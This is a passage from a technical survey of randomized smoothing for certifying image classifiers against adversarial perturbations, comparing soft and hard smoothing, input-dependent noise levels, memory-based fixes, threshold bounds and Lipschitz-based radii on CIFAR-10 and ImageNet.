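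LVM-RS gained 5.7 points at radius 0 for σ = 0.5, and 10.1 points at radius 0.5 for σ = 1.0, but only about 2 points at σ = 0.25. A switch from the one-score to the two-score radius would produce this pattern, because heavy noise spreads the scores over many classes. The two-score radius could also be computed from votes, so much of the gain at high noise may not come from replacing votes with soft scores.

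These results therefore do not overturn the finding of Zhai and colleagues that hard certificates were consistently larger. Zhai and colleagues used the same β for every image and the one-score radius for both classifiers, whereas LVM-RS chooses β for each image and uses the better radius formula. Neither paper includes the comparison that would settle the matter, which is to certify votes with Clopper–Pearson limits and the two-score radius on the same model as LVM-RS.

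### Climbing the radius in σ

The noise level can also vary by image. Suppose the network returns class A for every input that differs from x by at most 1 along one fixed direction, and another class for all other inputs. With 100,000 votes, the certified radius is 0.38 at σ = 0.1, 0.91 at σ = 0.3, 0.83 at σ = 0.5 and 0.46 at σ = 1.0. At small σ the number of samples caps the radius at 3.8σ, and at large σ too many noisy copies fall outside the region of A. The best σ depends on the size of this region, which differs between images.

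Alfarra, Bibi and colleagues (2020), in *Data-Dependent Randomized Smoothing*, find a good σ by gradient ascent on the soft radius. They write each noisy copy as x + σε̂, where ε̂ is standard normal noise. The distribution of ε̂ does not depend on σ, so the gradient passes through the network to σ. If ξ is the gap Φ⁻¹(z_A) − Φ⁻¹(z_B), the slope of the radius is

dR/dσ = ξ/2 + (σ/2) dξ/dσ.

The first term is positive. The second is usually negative, since more noise tends to narrow the gap.

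The search starts from the σ used in training. Each step draws fresh noise, averages the softmax scores, estimates the radius and moves σ by 0.0001 times the slope. Most experiments used a single noisy copy per step and up to several hundred steps. The hard classifier is then certified at the chosen σ with 100,000 new votes, so the soft radius is used only to choose σ. The search raised the time per image from 1.6 to 1.8 seconds on CIFAR-10 and from 109.5 to 136 seconds on ImageNet.

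The third column below also uses the search during training. All figures are certified accuracies at radius 0.5, for the best settings at that radius:

| Dataset and training | Fixed σ | σ chosen per image | Also during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, noisy images | 40.1% | 47.8% | 50.4% |
| CIFAR-10, SmoothAdv | 46.7% | 52.1% | 52.8% |
| CIFAR-10, MACER | 43.6% | 52.3% | 52.7% |
| ImageNet, noisy images | 49.0% | 53.6% | 58.4% |
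| ImageNet, SmoothAdv | 54.6% | 57.4% | 58.8% |

The published code makes the search cruder than the formula suggests because it clips scores to between 0.02 and 0.98 before applying Φ⁻¹. When a copy's score is above 0.98, the gap stays at 4.1 and its derivative is zero, so each step raises σ by about 0.0002 whatever the image. After 900 such steps, σ has risen by 0.18.

### Searching by the sign of the slope

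Kung and Chen argue that gradient ascent is poorly suited to this problem. Its convergence guarantees assume that the radius is a concave function of σ, which they found for at most 16% of CIFAR-10 images and no ImageNet images. Quasiconcavity is a weaker property, in which the radius rises to a single peak and then falls. They found it for 97% to 98% of the CIFAR-10 images and 90% to 93% of the ImageNet images. They checked only 20 random values of σ per image, so some of these curves may have small bumps that they missed.

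When the radius has a single peak as a function of σ, the sign of the slope is enough to locate the peak. The QCRS method searches between σ = 0.12 and σ = 0.5. At the midpoint it estimates the radius at a slightly larger and a slightly smaller σ, then discards the half on the side where the radius is smaller. Six steps of 1,000 network runs each bring σ to within 0.006 of the peak. QCRS then compares the result with the original σ and keeps whichever gives the larger radius. It needs no gradient, so it works directly on votes.

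On CIFAR-10 networks trained with σ = 0.25, the average certified radius was 0.429 with a fixed σ, 0.448 with gradient ascent and 0.509 with QCRS. At radius 0.5, certified accuracy was 41%, 44% and 54%, respectively. The gain from gradient ascent is less than half of what Alfarra and colleagues reported for networks trained on noisy images. Kung and Chen attribute this to the small number of noisy copies per step. They found that the gradient varies widely with so few copies, while its sign hardly changes above 500 copies. QCRS added about 7% to the certification time, half as much as gradient ascent.

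### A different classifier at every input

The randomized smoothing theorem applies to a single smoothed classifier. A system that chooses β or σ for each input may use different classifiers at x and x + δ, and the theorem does not cover that case.

Suppose a two-class network gives A a score of 0.6 on noisy copies in a half-space and 0.01 on the others. For each input, the system computes a radius from votes and another from the softmax at β = 1, then returns the class with the larger radius. At an input where 62% of the copies score 0.6, votes give A a radius of 0.31σ and the softmax gives B 0.32σ, so the system returns B. Moving the input by 0.026σ raises the share to 63%. Votes then give A 0.33σ and the softmax gives B 0.30σ, so the system returns A.

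Both certificates are correct, and each certifies a radius more than ten times the distance that changed the answer. Adding more temperatures would move the point where the system switches, but not remove it.

An attacker can exploit this because the system receives only x + δ and picks β or σ for that input. Delattre and colleagues correctly state in their appendix that the guarantee covers the classifier selected for x, but it does not cover LVM-RS as a whole. *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing* (2022) raises the same objection against several methods that choose σ for each input, including the first version of Alfarra and colleagues' paper, and calls their results "not trustworthy". *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (2025) also warns that x and x + δ must share the same smoothed classifier and noise distribution.

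### Remembering certified regions

Alfarra and colleagues later added a memory that stores each certified input with its class and certified ball. If a new input falls inside a stored ball of a different class, the system gives it the stored class and shrinks its ball to fit inside the stored one. If it lies outside but the two balls overlap, the system shrinks the new ball until they no longer do. Stored balls of different classes therefore never overlap. Kung and Chen recommend the same memory for deploying QCRS.

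The system's answers now depend on the order in which inputs arrive, as Alfarra and colleagues acknowledge. The system must also compare each new input with everything it has stored. Sun and colleagues add that this rules out processing inputs in parallel.

More seriously, the memory only protects images the system has already seen. An attacker has no reason to submit the clean image x first, and one who starts with x + δ gets whatever answer the system gives there. If x arrives later and falls in the stored ball, it gets the same answer.

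Alfarra and colleagues also concede that the memory would work with any radius. A system could assign its first image a radius of 100 and then give every later image inside that ball the same class. Its answers would be consistent but very inaccurate. The soundness therefore comes from the memory, and smoothing only supplies radii small enough to do little harm to accuracy. In their experiments, the test images were far apart compared with the certified radii, so balls of different classes never overlapped and the memory never changed an answer. The experiments therefore did not test how the fix handles overlaps.

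### Letting σ vary slowly

*Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing* instead proves a certificate for a σ that changes gradually with the input. It assumes that log σ changes by at most r per unit of distance and computes the radius from the worst σ this allows at each distance.

The high dimension of the input makes r tiny. On CIFAR-10, noise vectors have a length of about 55σ, give or take 0.7σ. Lowering σ by 5% shortens them by about 2.8σ, four times that spread, so a worst-case network could use the length of the noise to answer differently for each σ. The paper shows that, for a vote share of 0.999, no pair of inputs, however close, has a certificate if the smaller σ is below 95.3% of the larger on CIFAR-10 or below 99.4% on ImageNet.

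The paper's own design raises σ for images far from their 20 nearest training images, with r = 0.01 or 0.02. On CIFAR-10 and MNIST, certified accuracy was higher than with a constant σ at σ = 0.12 and 0.25 but generally lower at 0.5. Accuracy on unperturbed images did not change significantly. Numerical problems prevented the design's use on ImageNet. The survey *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) reports that the design removes the dependence on order but does not notably improve certified accuracy.

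### Certifying the choice itself

Sun and colleagues choose σ from a few values and certify that it stays constant near x. Suppose the system uses the same σ everywhere within R_σ of x, and the classifier smoothed with that σ has a certified radius of R_c at x. Then the system's answer cannot change within min(R_σ, R_c) of x, because the system is a single smoothed classifier in that region. The proof uses the Lipschitz lemma, and a computer-checked version exists.

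In their system, a second smoothed classifier picks σ from 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0, and its own certified radius supplies R_σ. Each of the two certificates gets a failure probability of α/2. Certification takes 22.6 seconds per image instead of 14.1. With the same pretrained model throughout, the certified accuracies on CIFAR-10 were:

| Radius | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.25 | 86.6% | 57.0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
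| σ = 0.5 | 73.5% | 49.5% | 28.6% | 11.2% | 0 |
| σ = 1.0 | 48.0% | 32.2% | 19.3% | 10.3% | 4.9% |
| σ chosen per image | 68.3% | 41.3% | 19.9% | 7.6% | 3.5% |

The system certifies some images at every radius in the table, which neither of the smaller fixed values of σ does. But at least one fixed σ does better at each radius, and σ = 0.5 does better at every radius up to 1.5. Fine-tuning the classifier to the chosen noise levels raised the values in the last row to 45.3% at radius 0.5 and 6.7% at radius 2.0. Most of the advantage that Alfarra et al. and Kung and Chen report disappears here, where the choice of σ has to be as robust as the prediction.

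### The temperature case

Sun and colleagues choose σ for each input, but no published work appears to certify a system that chooses β this way. Their argument also applies to β, because a system that uses the same β and σ throughout a ball is a single soft smoothed classifier there. A second classifier would have to choose these values and certify that its choice stays the same throughout the ball.

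The Lipschitz lemma also gives a certificate for the rule that LVM-RS follows. This argument is not in the papers. Fix a list of maps, and let the system return the class with the largest two-score radius anywhere on the list. For each map, define the margin of class c as

(σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(z_c) − Φ⁻¹(largest score of any other class)).

This margin is the certified radius for the leading class and at most zero for the others. By the lemma, a perturbation δ changes each of the two terms in brackets by at most ‖δ‖/σ, so it changes the margin by at most ‖δ‖. A class's best margin over the whole list therefore also changes by at most ‖δ‖. The system returns the class with the highest best margin, so its answer cannot change until ‖δ‖ reaches half the gap between the two highest.

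If all the maps agree on the class, this half-distance is the mean of the largest and smallest radii on the list. If they disagree, it can be very small. In the network above, it is about 0.006σ at the input where 62% of the copies score 0.6. The flattest softmax that LVM-RS considers has β = 0.02 and a radius close to zero, so even when all the maps agree, this argument certifies only about half the radius that LVM-RS reports. A shorter list of maps with similar radii loses less. The argument also covers a list of noise levels, because the factor σ/2 cancels the dependence on σ. With finite samples, it needs confidence limits that hold for every entry on the list at once.

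Choosing one β in advance on separate images avoids the problem because every input then gets the same classifier. Delattre and colleagues do not report results for a fixed β, so it is unclear how much of their gain would remain.

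## Radii that use more than the average score

The standard radius has to hold for every function with the same average score. The worst of these jumps from 0 to 1 across a flat surface, which is very different from the output of a real softmax network. Knowing how the scores are distributed over the noisy copies rules out this function, and so does a limit on how fast the network's output can change.

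### A floor built from thresholds

Kumar and colleagues use the distribution of scores over the noisy copies as well as the average. They give the example of a network whose score for a class is 0.55 on every noisy copy. The average alone guarantees a score above one half only up to a radius of 0.13σ. That figure assumes the worst case, a network that scores 0 on 45% of the copies and 1 on the rest, which the distribution rules out.

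Their bound starts from a set of thresholds s₁ < s₂ < … < s_m between 0 and 1, with s₀ = 0. Take the score h on one noisy copy, and add up the steps s_i − s_{i−1} for every threshold that h reaches. The total is the highest threshold that h reaches, so it is never more than h. Averaging over the noise gives

H(x) ≥ Σ (s_i − s_{i−1}) p_i,

where p_i is the share of noisy copies with a score of at least s_i. Whether a copy reaches a threshold is a yes-or-no event, like a vote, so the Lipschitz lemma applies to each share. After a perturbation δ, the share is still at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_i) − ‖δ‖/σ). Hence

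H(x + δ) ≥ Σ (s_i − s_{i−1}) Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_i) − ‖δ‖/σ).

Suppose there are two classes and A scores 0.9 on 50% of the noisy copies, 0.7 on 40%, 0.4 on 9% and 0 on 1%. The average is 0.766, so the standard radius is 0.73σ. With thresholds at 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9, a perturbation of length σ has this effect:

| Threshold | Step | Share at x | Lowest share at distance σ | Contribution at distance σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
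| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.99 | 0.908 | 0.363 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.90 | 0.611 | 0.183 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.159 | 0.032 |

The contributions add up to 0.58, so A still wins at this distance. Using the average alone guarantees only 0.39. The lower bound falls to one half at 1.32σ, almost twice the standard radius. Most of the guarantee comes from the lowest threshold, because nearly every noisy copy reaches it and a share that starts near 1 falls slowly as the distance grows.

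The same sum can certify the confidence itself, which was Kumar and colleagues' goal. In this example, the average provably stays above 0.6 up to a distance of 0.90σ, compared with 0.47σ when the bound uses only the average.

When scores take only the threshold values, this floor is the highest that can be proved from the shares. The worst case is a staircase of scores, with steps perpendicular to the perturbation and the highest scores on the side away from it, which makes every share fall as fast as the lemma allows. For the earlier network that scores 0.99 on 55% of the copies and 0.49 on the rest, thresholds at those two scores raise the radius from 0.72σ to 2.18σ. The answer changes at exactly that distance if the high scores fill a half-space.

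Badly placed thresholds can give a smaller radius than the average score does. In the three-threshold example, using only the threshold 0.4 gives a floor below 0.4 even at x, which certifies nothing.

With more than two classes, the bound can be applied to the margin, which is A's score minus the largest rival score on each noisy copy. The margin lies between −1 and 1, so the sum starts from −1 instead of 0. A stays ahead of every rival as long as the floor on the average margin is positive. For the ten-class network that gives "cat" 0.46 and every other class 0.06, the margin is always 0.40, so the radius is unlimited with infinitely many samples, compared with 0.73σ for the two-score radius.

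### Estimating all the shares at once

A certificate needs a lower limit on every share, and all the limits must hold together. Kumar and colleagues use the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, which covers every possible threshold at once. With probability at least 1 − α, no measured share differs from the true share by more than

√(ln(2/α)/(2n)).

At α = 0.001 and n = 100,000, this margin is 0.0062. Adding thresholds does not widen it, even if they are chosen after seeing the scores.

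The margin is too wide for shares near 1 because it is the same as for shares near one half. The lower limit on a share can never exceed 0.9938, which corresponds to a radius of 2.5σ, while Clopper–Pearson allows 3.8σ for unanimous votes. The network that always scores 0.55 gets a certified radius of 1.17σ, although its true radius is unlimited. Choosing one threshold from a first batch and using a Clopper–Pearson limit on its share would raise that network's certified radius to about 2.5σ.

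In the three-threshold example, sampling lowers the radius from 1.32σ to 1.23σ, still far above the 0.73σ that the average score would certify with infinitely many samples. But the hard classifier built from the same network has a vote share of 0.90 and a certified radius of 1.26σ at the same n. Using the score distribution therefore gives the soft classifier about the same radius as the hard one in this example.

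### The experiments and the reviews

Kumar and colleagues tested the bound on CIFAR-10 with a 110-layer network and on ImageNet. They fixed a cutoff for the average score or the margin and measured, at each radius, the share of images whose confidence provably stayed above the cutoff. The threshold bound gave significantly larger radii than the average alone on both datasets. They reported the results as curves, without a single number for the gain.

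The reviewers of the paper by Kumar and colleagues disagreed about how much of this was new. One pointed out that Salman and colleagues had already described soft smoothing. This reviewer showed that the bound from the average alone follows from Salman and colleagues' lemma in a few lines, but considered the threshold bound a real contribution. According to the meta-review, some reviewers doubted the novelty of the technical results, but all agreed that using the full distribution of scores deserved publication.

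The first reviewer's other objection is harder to answer. The experiments compare two certificates for soft smoothing but don't compare either with hard smoothing, so they give no reason to use soft smoothing. The reviewer also noted that neural networks' confidence scores are often unreliable, and saw a correlation between score and certified radius in the paper's plot. If the correlation is real, an ordinary radius already gives some information about confidence.

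Conformal prediction returns a set of labels that contains the true one with a chosen probability. It chooses the labels by comparing a graded score with a threshold, so votes are not an obvious substitute for scores. An attacker can push the true label out of the set by lowering its score. An earlier defence smoothed the scores and used only their average to bound how much an attack could change the result. *Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2024) replaced that bound with the one Kumar and colleagues had derived from the distribution of scores. This made the sets smaller with the same guarantee, and the method outperformed the earlier one on every dataset and measure tested.

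Zargarbashi and colleagues also describe the two bounds as one optimisation problem, where the goal is to find the score function that an attacker could exploit most. The first bound allows any function with the right average, and the second allows only those with the right share of scores below each threshold. Adding constraints can only shrink the set of allowed functions, so a bound that uses the full distribution is never worse than one that uses only the average.

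### A network with a limited slope

A limit on the network's slope gives a certificate without any noise. If the vector of class scores changes by at most L per unit of distance, the prediction cannot change within

(leading score − second score)/(√2 L).

In *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on such networks, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) stress that this takes a single run of the network and involves no failure probability. The difficulty is knowing L and keeping it small.

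Delattre and colleagues combine the two ideas. Suppose that a class score between 0 and 1 changes by at most L per unit of distance. Then the slope of its average over Gaussian noise is at most

L · erf(1/(2^{3/2} Lσ)).

The erf factor is the probability that a normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation σ lies between −1/(2L) and 1/(2L).

The proof pairs each noise vector with its mirror image. Let s be the component of the noise ε along the direction of the perturbation, and let ε′ be the vector with that component reversed. Both vectors are equally likely, so Stein's identity gives the slope of the average as

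(1/(2σ²)) E[s (h(x + ε) − h(x + ε′))].

The two scores differ by at most 1, because both lie between 0 and 1, and by at most 2L|s|, because the two copies are 2|s| apart. Averaging the smaller of these two limits over s gives the formula.

The worst case is now a ramp, which climbs from 0 to 1 at slope L over a width of 1/L, centred on x. The slope of its average is L times the probability that the noise lands on the ramp. With very little noise, every copy lands on it and smoothing changes nothing. With a lot of noise, the ramp is so narrow by comparison that it might as well be a cliff:

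| σ | Limit from smoothing alone | Limit from the network alone | Combined limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1/L | 3.99L | L | 1.00L |
| 0.2/L | 1.99L | L | 0.99L |
| 0.4/L | 1.00L | L | 0.79L |
| 1/L | 0.40L | L | 0.38L |
| 2/L | 0.20L | L | 0.20L |

The two effects reinforce each other only when they are about equally strong. Delattre and colleagues show that the gain is largest at σ = 1/(L√(2π)) ≈ 0.4/L, where the combined limit is 21% below either limit alone and the certified radius is about a quarter larger.

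For smoothing alone, Delattre and colleagues get a limit of 0.40/σ, half of Salman and colleagues' constant. They attribute the factor of 2 to the slope assumption, but as noted earlier, it follows from the scores being between 0 and 1 alone.

### The CIFAR-10 comparison

To test the combined bound, Delattre and colleagues used a network whose construction guarantees L ≤ 5, trained on images with noise of σ = 0.4. They mapped its logits to scores with a version of sparsemax in which the scores add up to 3 instead of 1, which allows larger margins. The matching noise level is then 3/(5√π) ≈ 0.34. With 10,000 samples per image, they report these certified accuracies:

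| Radius | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network's slope alone | 40% | 33.57% | 27.18% | 24.59% | 13.65% | 9.15% |
| Smoothing alone | 47.9% | 31.99% | 28.17% | 27.86% | 6.42% | 0 |
| Combined | 52.56% | 46.17% | 39.09% | 35.08% | 21.9% | 13.53% |

The combined bound certifies the most images at every radius. At radius 0.25, it certifies 39.09% of them, compared with 28.17% for smoothing alone and 27.18% for the slope alone. It takes 0.9 seconds per image, like ordinary smoothing, while the slope alone takes 0.004 seconds.

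Some of the figures don't fit the theory, though. If both smoothed rows use the same classifier, as the description implies, they differ only in the slope limit, and every radius in the last row should be about 1.27 times the corresponding radius in the row above. An image with a combined radius of 0.25 would then have a radius of about 0.20 from smoothing alone. Only 31.99% of images reach even 0.19 from smoothing alone, so at most 31.99% can have a combined radius of 0.25, but the table gives 39.09%. The entry at 0.28 has the same problem. Part of the gain at these two radii must come from some other difference between the runs.

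The smoothing row is also weaker than standard smoothing. It uses a linear bound on the averaged scores, which here gives a radius of at most 3/(5√2) ≈ 0.42, so the entry at radius 0.5 is zero. Dividing the scores by 3 would allow the usual two-score radius, which has no such limit, but the experiment does not include this version.

With two classes and σ = 0.4/L, the combined linear bound gives a larger radius than the two-score formula when the average score is below about 0.9. At an average of 0.6, for example, it certifies 0.32σ instead of 0.25σ. Above about 0.9, the two-score formula gives the larger radius.

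### The slope of Φ⁻¹ of the average

A better bound would keep Φ⁻¹ and use the slope as well. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* proves one. Let a score between 0 and 1 have slope at most L, and let z be its average at some input. The slope of Φ⁻¹ of the average at that input is at most

L [Φ((s₀ + 1/L)/σ) − Φ(s₀/σ)] / φ(Φ⁻¹(z)),

where s₀ is the solution of

z = 1 − L ∫ Φ(s/σ) ds, integrated from s₀ to s₀ + 1/L.

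The worst case is again a ramp of slope L, but it starts at s₀, chosen so that its average is z. The 2024 bound corresponds to a ramp centred on the input, where z is one half. As L grows, the ramp approaches a step and the limit rises towards the usual 1/σ.

The paper applies Φ⁻¹ to each of the top two averages, divides each result by its own slope limit, and takes half the difference as the radius. To be safe, each limit should be the largest value within a ball around the input.

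There is also a more direct way to read the theorem, which the paper does not give. The worst case at each average is the same ramp in a different position. The one-score radius is therefore the distance one has to move a single ramp to bring its average down from z to one half:

| Lσ | Radius at an average of 0.9 | Radius at an average of 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| No limit on the slope | 1.28σ | 2.33σ |
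| 1 | 1.33σ | 2.42σ |
| 0.48 | 1.50σ | 2.69σ |
| 0.2 | 2.31σ | 3.76σ |

The third row matches the paper's illustration, which uses L = 4 and σ = 0.12. At an average of 0.9, dividing by the slope limit at the input gives a radius of 1.48σ, almost the same as moving the ramp gives.

The paper's experiment trained LiResNet, an architecture designed to have a small slope, on CIFAR-10 images with noise of σ = 0.5 and then smoothed it with σ = 0.12. The adjusted radii brought the curve of certified accuracy closer to the accuracy measured under attack. The paper concludes that part of the gap between certified and observed robustness comes from ignoring the slope. But the attack targeted the network instead of its smoothed version. The paper acknowledges that a stronger attack would probably lower the measured accuracy, so some of the gap may come from the weakness of the attack.

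### Estimated slopes and provable slopes

The paper presents the adjusted radii as approximations, and they are not certificates. The theorem requires a proven upper limit on the slope, but the experiment estimated the slope by gradient ascent, which can miss the steepest change. The theorem's ramp argument also requires the limit to hold wherever the noise lands. The published estimates come from within 0.15 of an input, while noise with σ = 0.12 typically moves a CIFAR-10 image by about 6.7.

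The provable alternative is to multiply the slope limits of the network's layers. Here is how the two compare on some of the networks in the paper:

| Network | Noise in training | Slope found by search | Product over layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | none | 22 | 37 |
| LiResNet | 0.5 | 4.8 | 6 |
| ResNet-110 | none | 235 | 2.34 × 10¹⁰ |
| ResNet-110 | 0.5 | 19 | 9.71 × 10⁹ |
| ResNet-110 | 1.0 | 3.8 | 1.32 × 10¹¹ |

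For the ordinary 110-layer network trained at σ = 0.5, the product is about 500 million times the estimate. The product is accurate only if the direction each layer stretches most is also the direction the next layer stretches most, which rarely happens. In a linear network with 110 layers that each stretch by at most 2, the product is 2¹¹⁰, or about 10³³. The paper reports a random linear network of that depth with a product of 2.6 × 10⁵ and a true slope of zero to numerical precision. Activation functions that set negative values to zero reduce the true slope further, which the product also doesn't account for.

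With a slope limit of 10¹⁰, the ramp is practically a step, so the provable version of the theorem returns the standard radius for such a network. A better estimate of the slope would hardly help. At σ = 0.5, a slope of 19 gives Lσ = 9.5, and the radius grows by less than 1% even if the estimate of 19 is exactly right. Training with more noise makes the network less steep, but smoothing with more noise also reduces the slope's effect on the radius. At σ = 1.0 and L = 3.8, the gain is still below 1%.

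Networks with a slope limit by design are the exception. LiResNet's proven product of 6 is close to the estimate of 4.8. With σ = 0.12, using it would raise the certified radius at an average score of 0.9 from 1.28σ to 1.38σ. At σ = 0.5, the gain disappears again. Brau and colleagues caution that, for ordinary networks, a tighter estimate of L does not by itself produce large radii, because nothing in ordinary training pushes the decision boundary away from the images.

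### Why votes gain nothing

Knowing the distribution of the scores or a limit on their slope doesn't improve the certificate for votes. A vote is 0 or 1, so the share of noisy copies that reach any threshold between 0 and 1 is just the vote share, and the sum over thresholds reduces to the standard bound. A vote also jumps from 0 to 1 at the decision boundary, so its slope has no limit. Brau and colleagues note that this is true of any classifier that returns labels, unless it always returns the same label.

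Softmax scores do have a limited slope if the logits do, but the limit grows in proportion to β. Take a two-class network whose logit gap is a linear function of the input with slope 1, and an input where the gap is 1. With σ = 0.5, the smoothed classifier changes its answer at a distance of exactly 2σ, whatever β is. The slope of the score is at most β/4, which gives these radii with infinitely many samples:

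| Scores | Average score | Radius from the average alone | Radius with the slope limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, β = 1 | 0.721 | 0.58σ | 1.77σ |
| Softmax, β = 4 | 0.932 | 1.49σ | 1.73σ |
| Softmax, β = 16 | 0.974 | 1.95σ | 1.97σ |
| Votes | 0.977 | 2.00σ | – |

The slope limit recovers most of the certified radius that a flat softmax loses, but it adds almost nothing at β = 16, the value that Zhai and colleagues used in training. For a linear classifier, the standard radius computed from votes already equals the true distance to the decision boundary, so it needs no correction.
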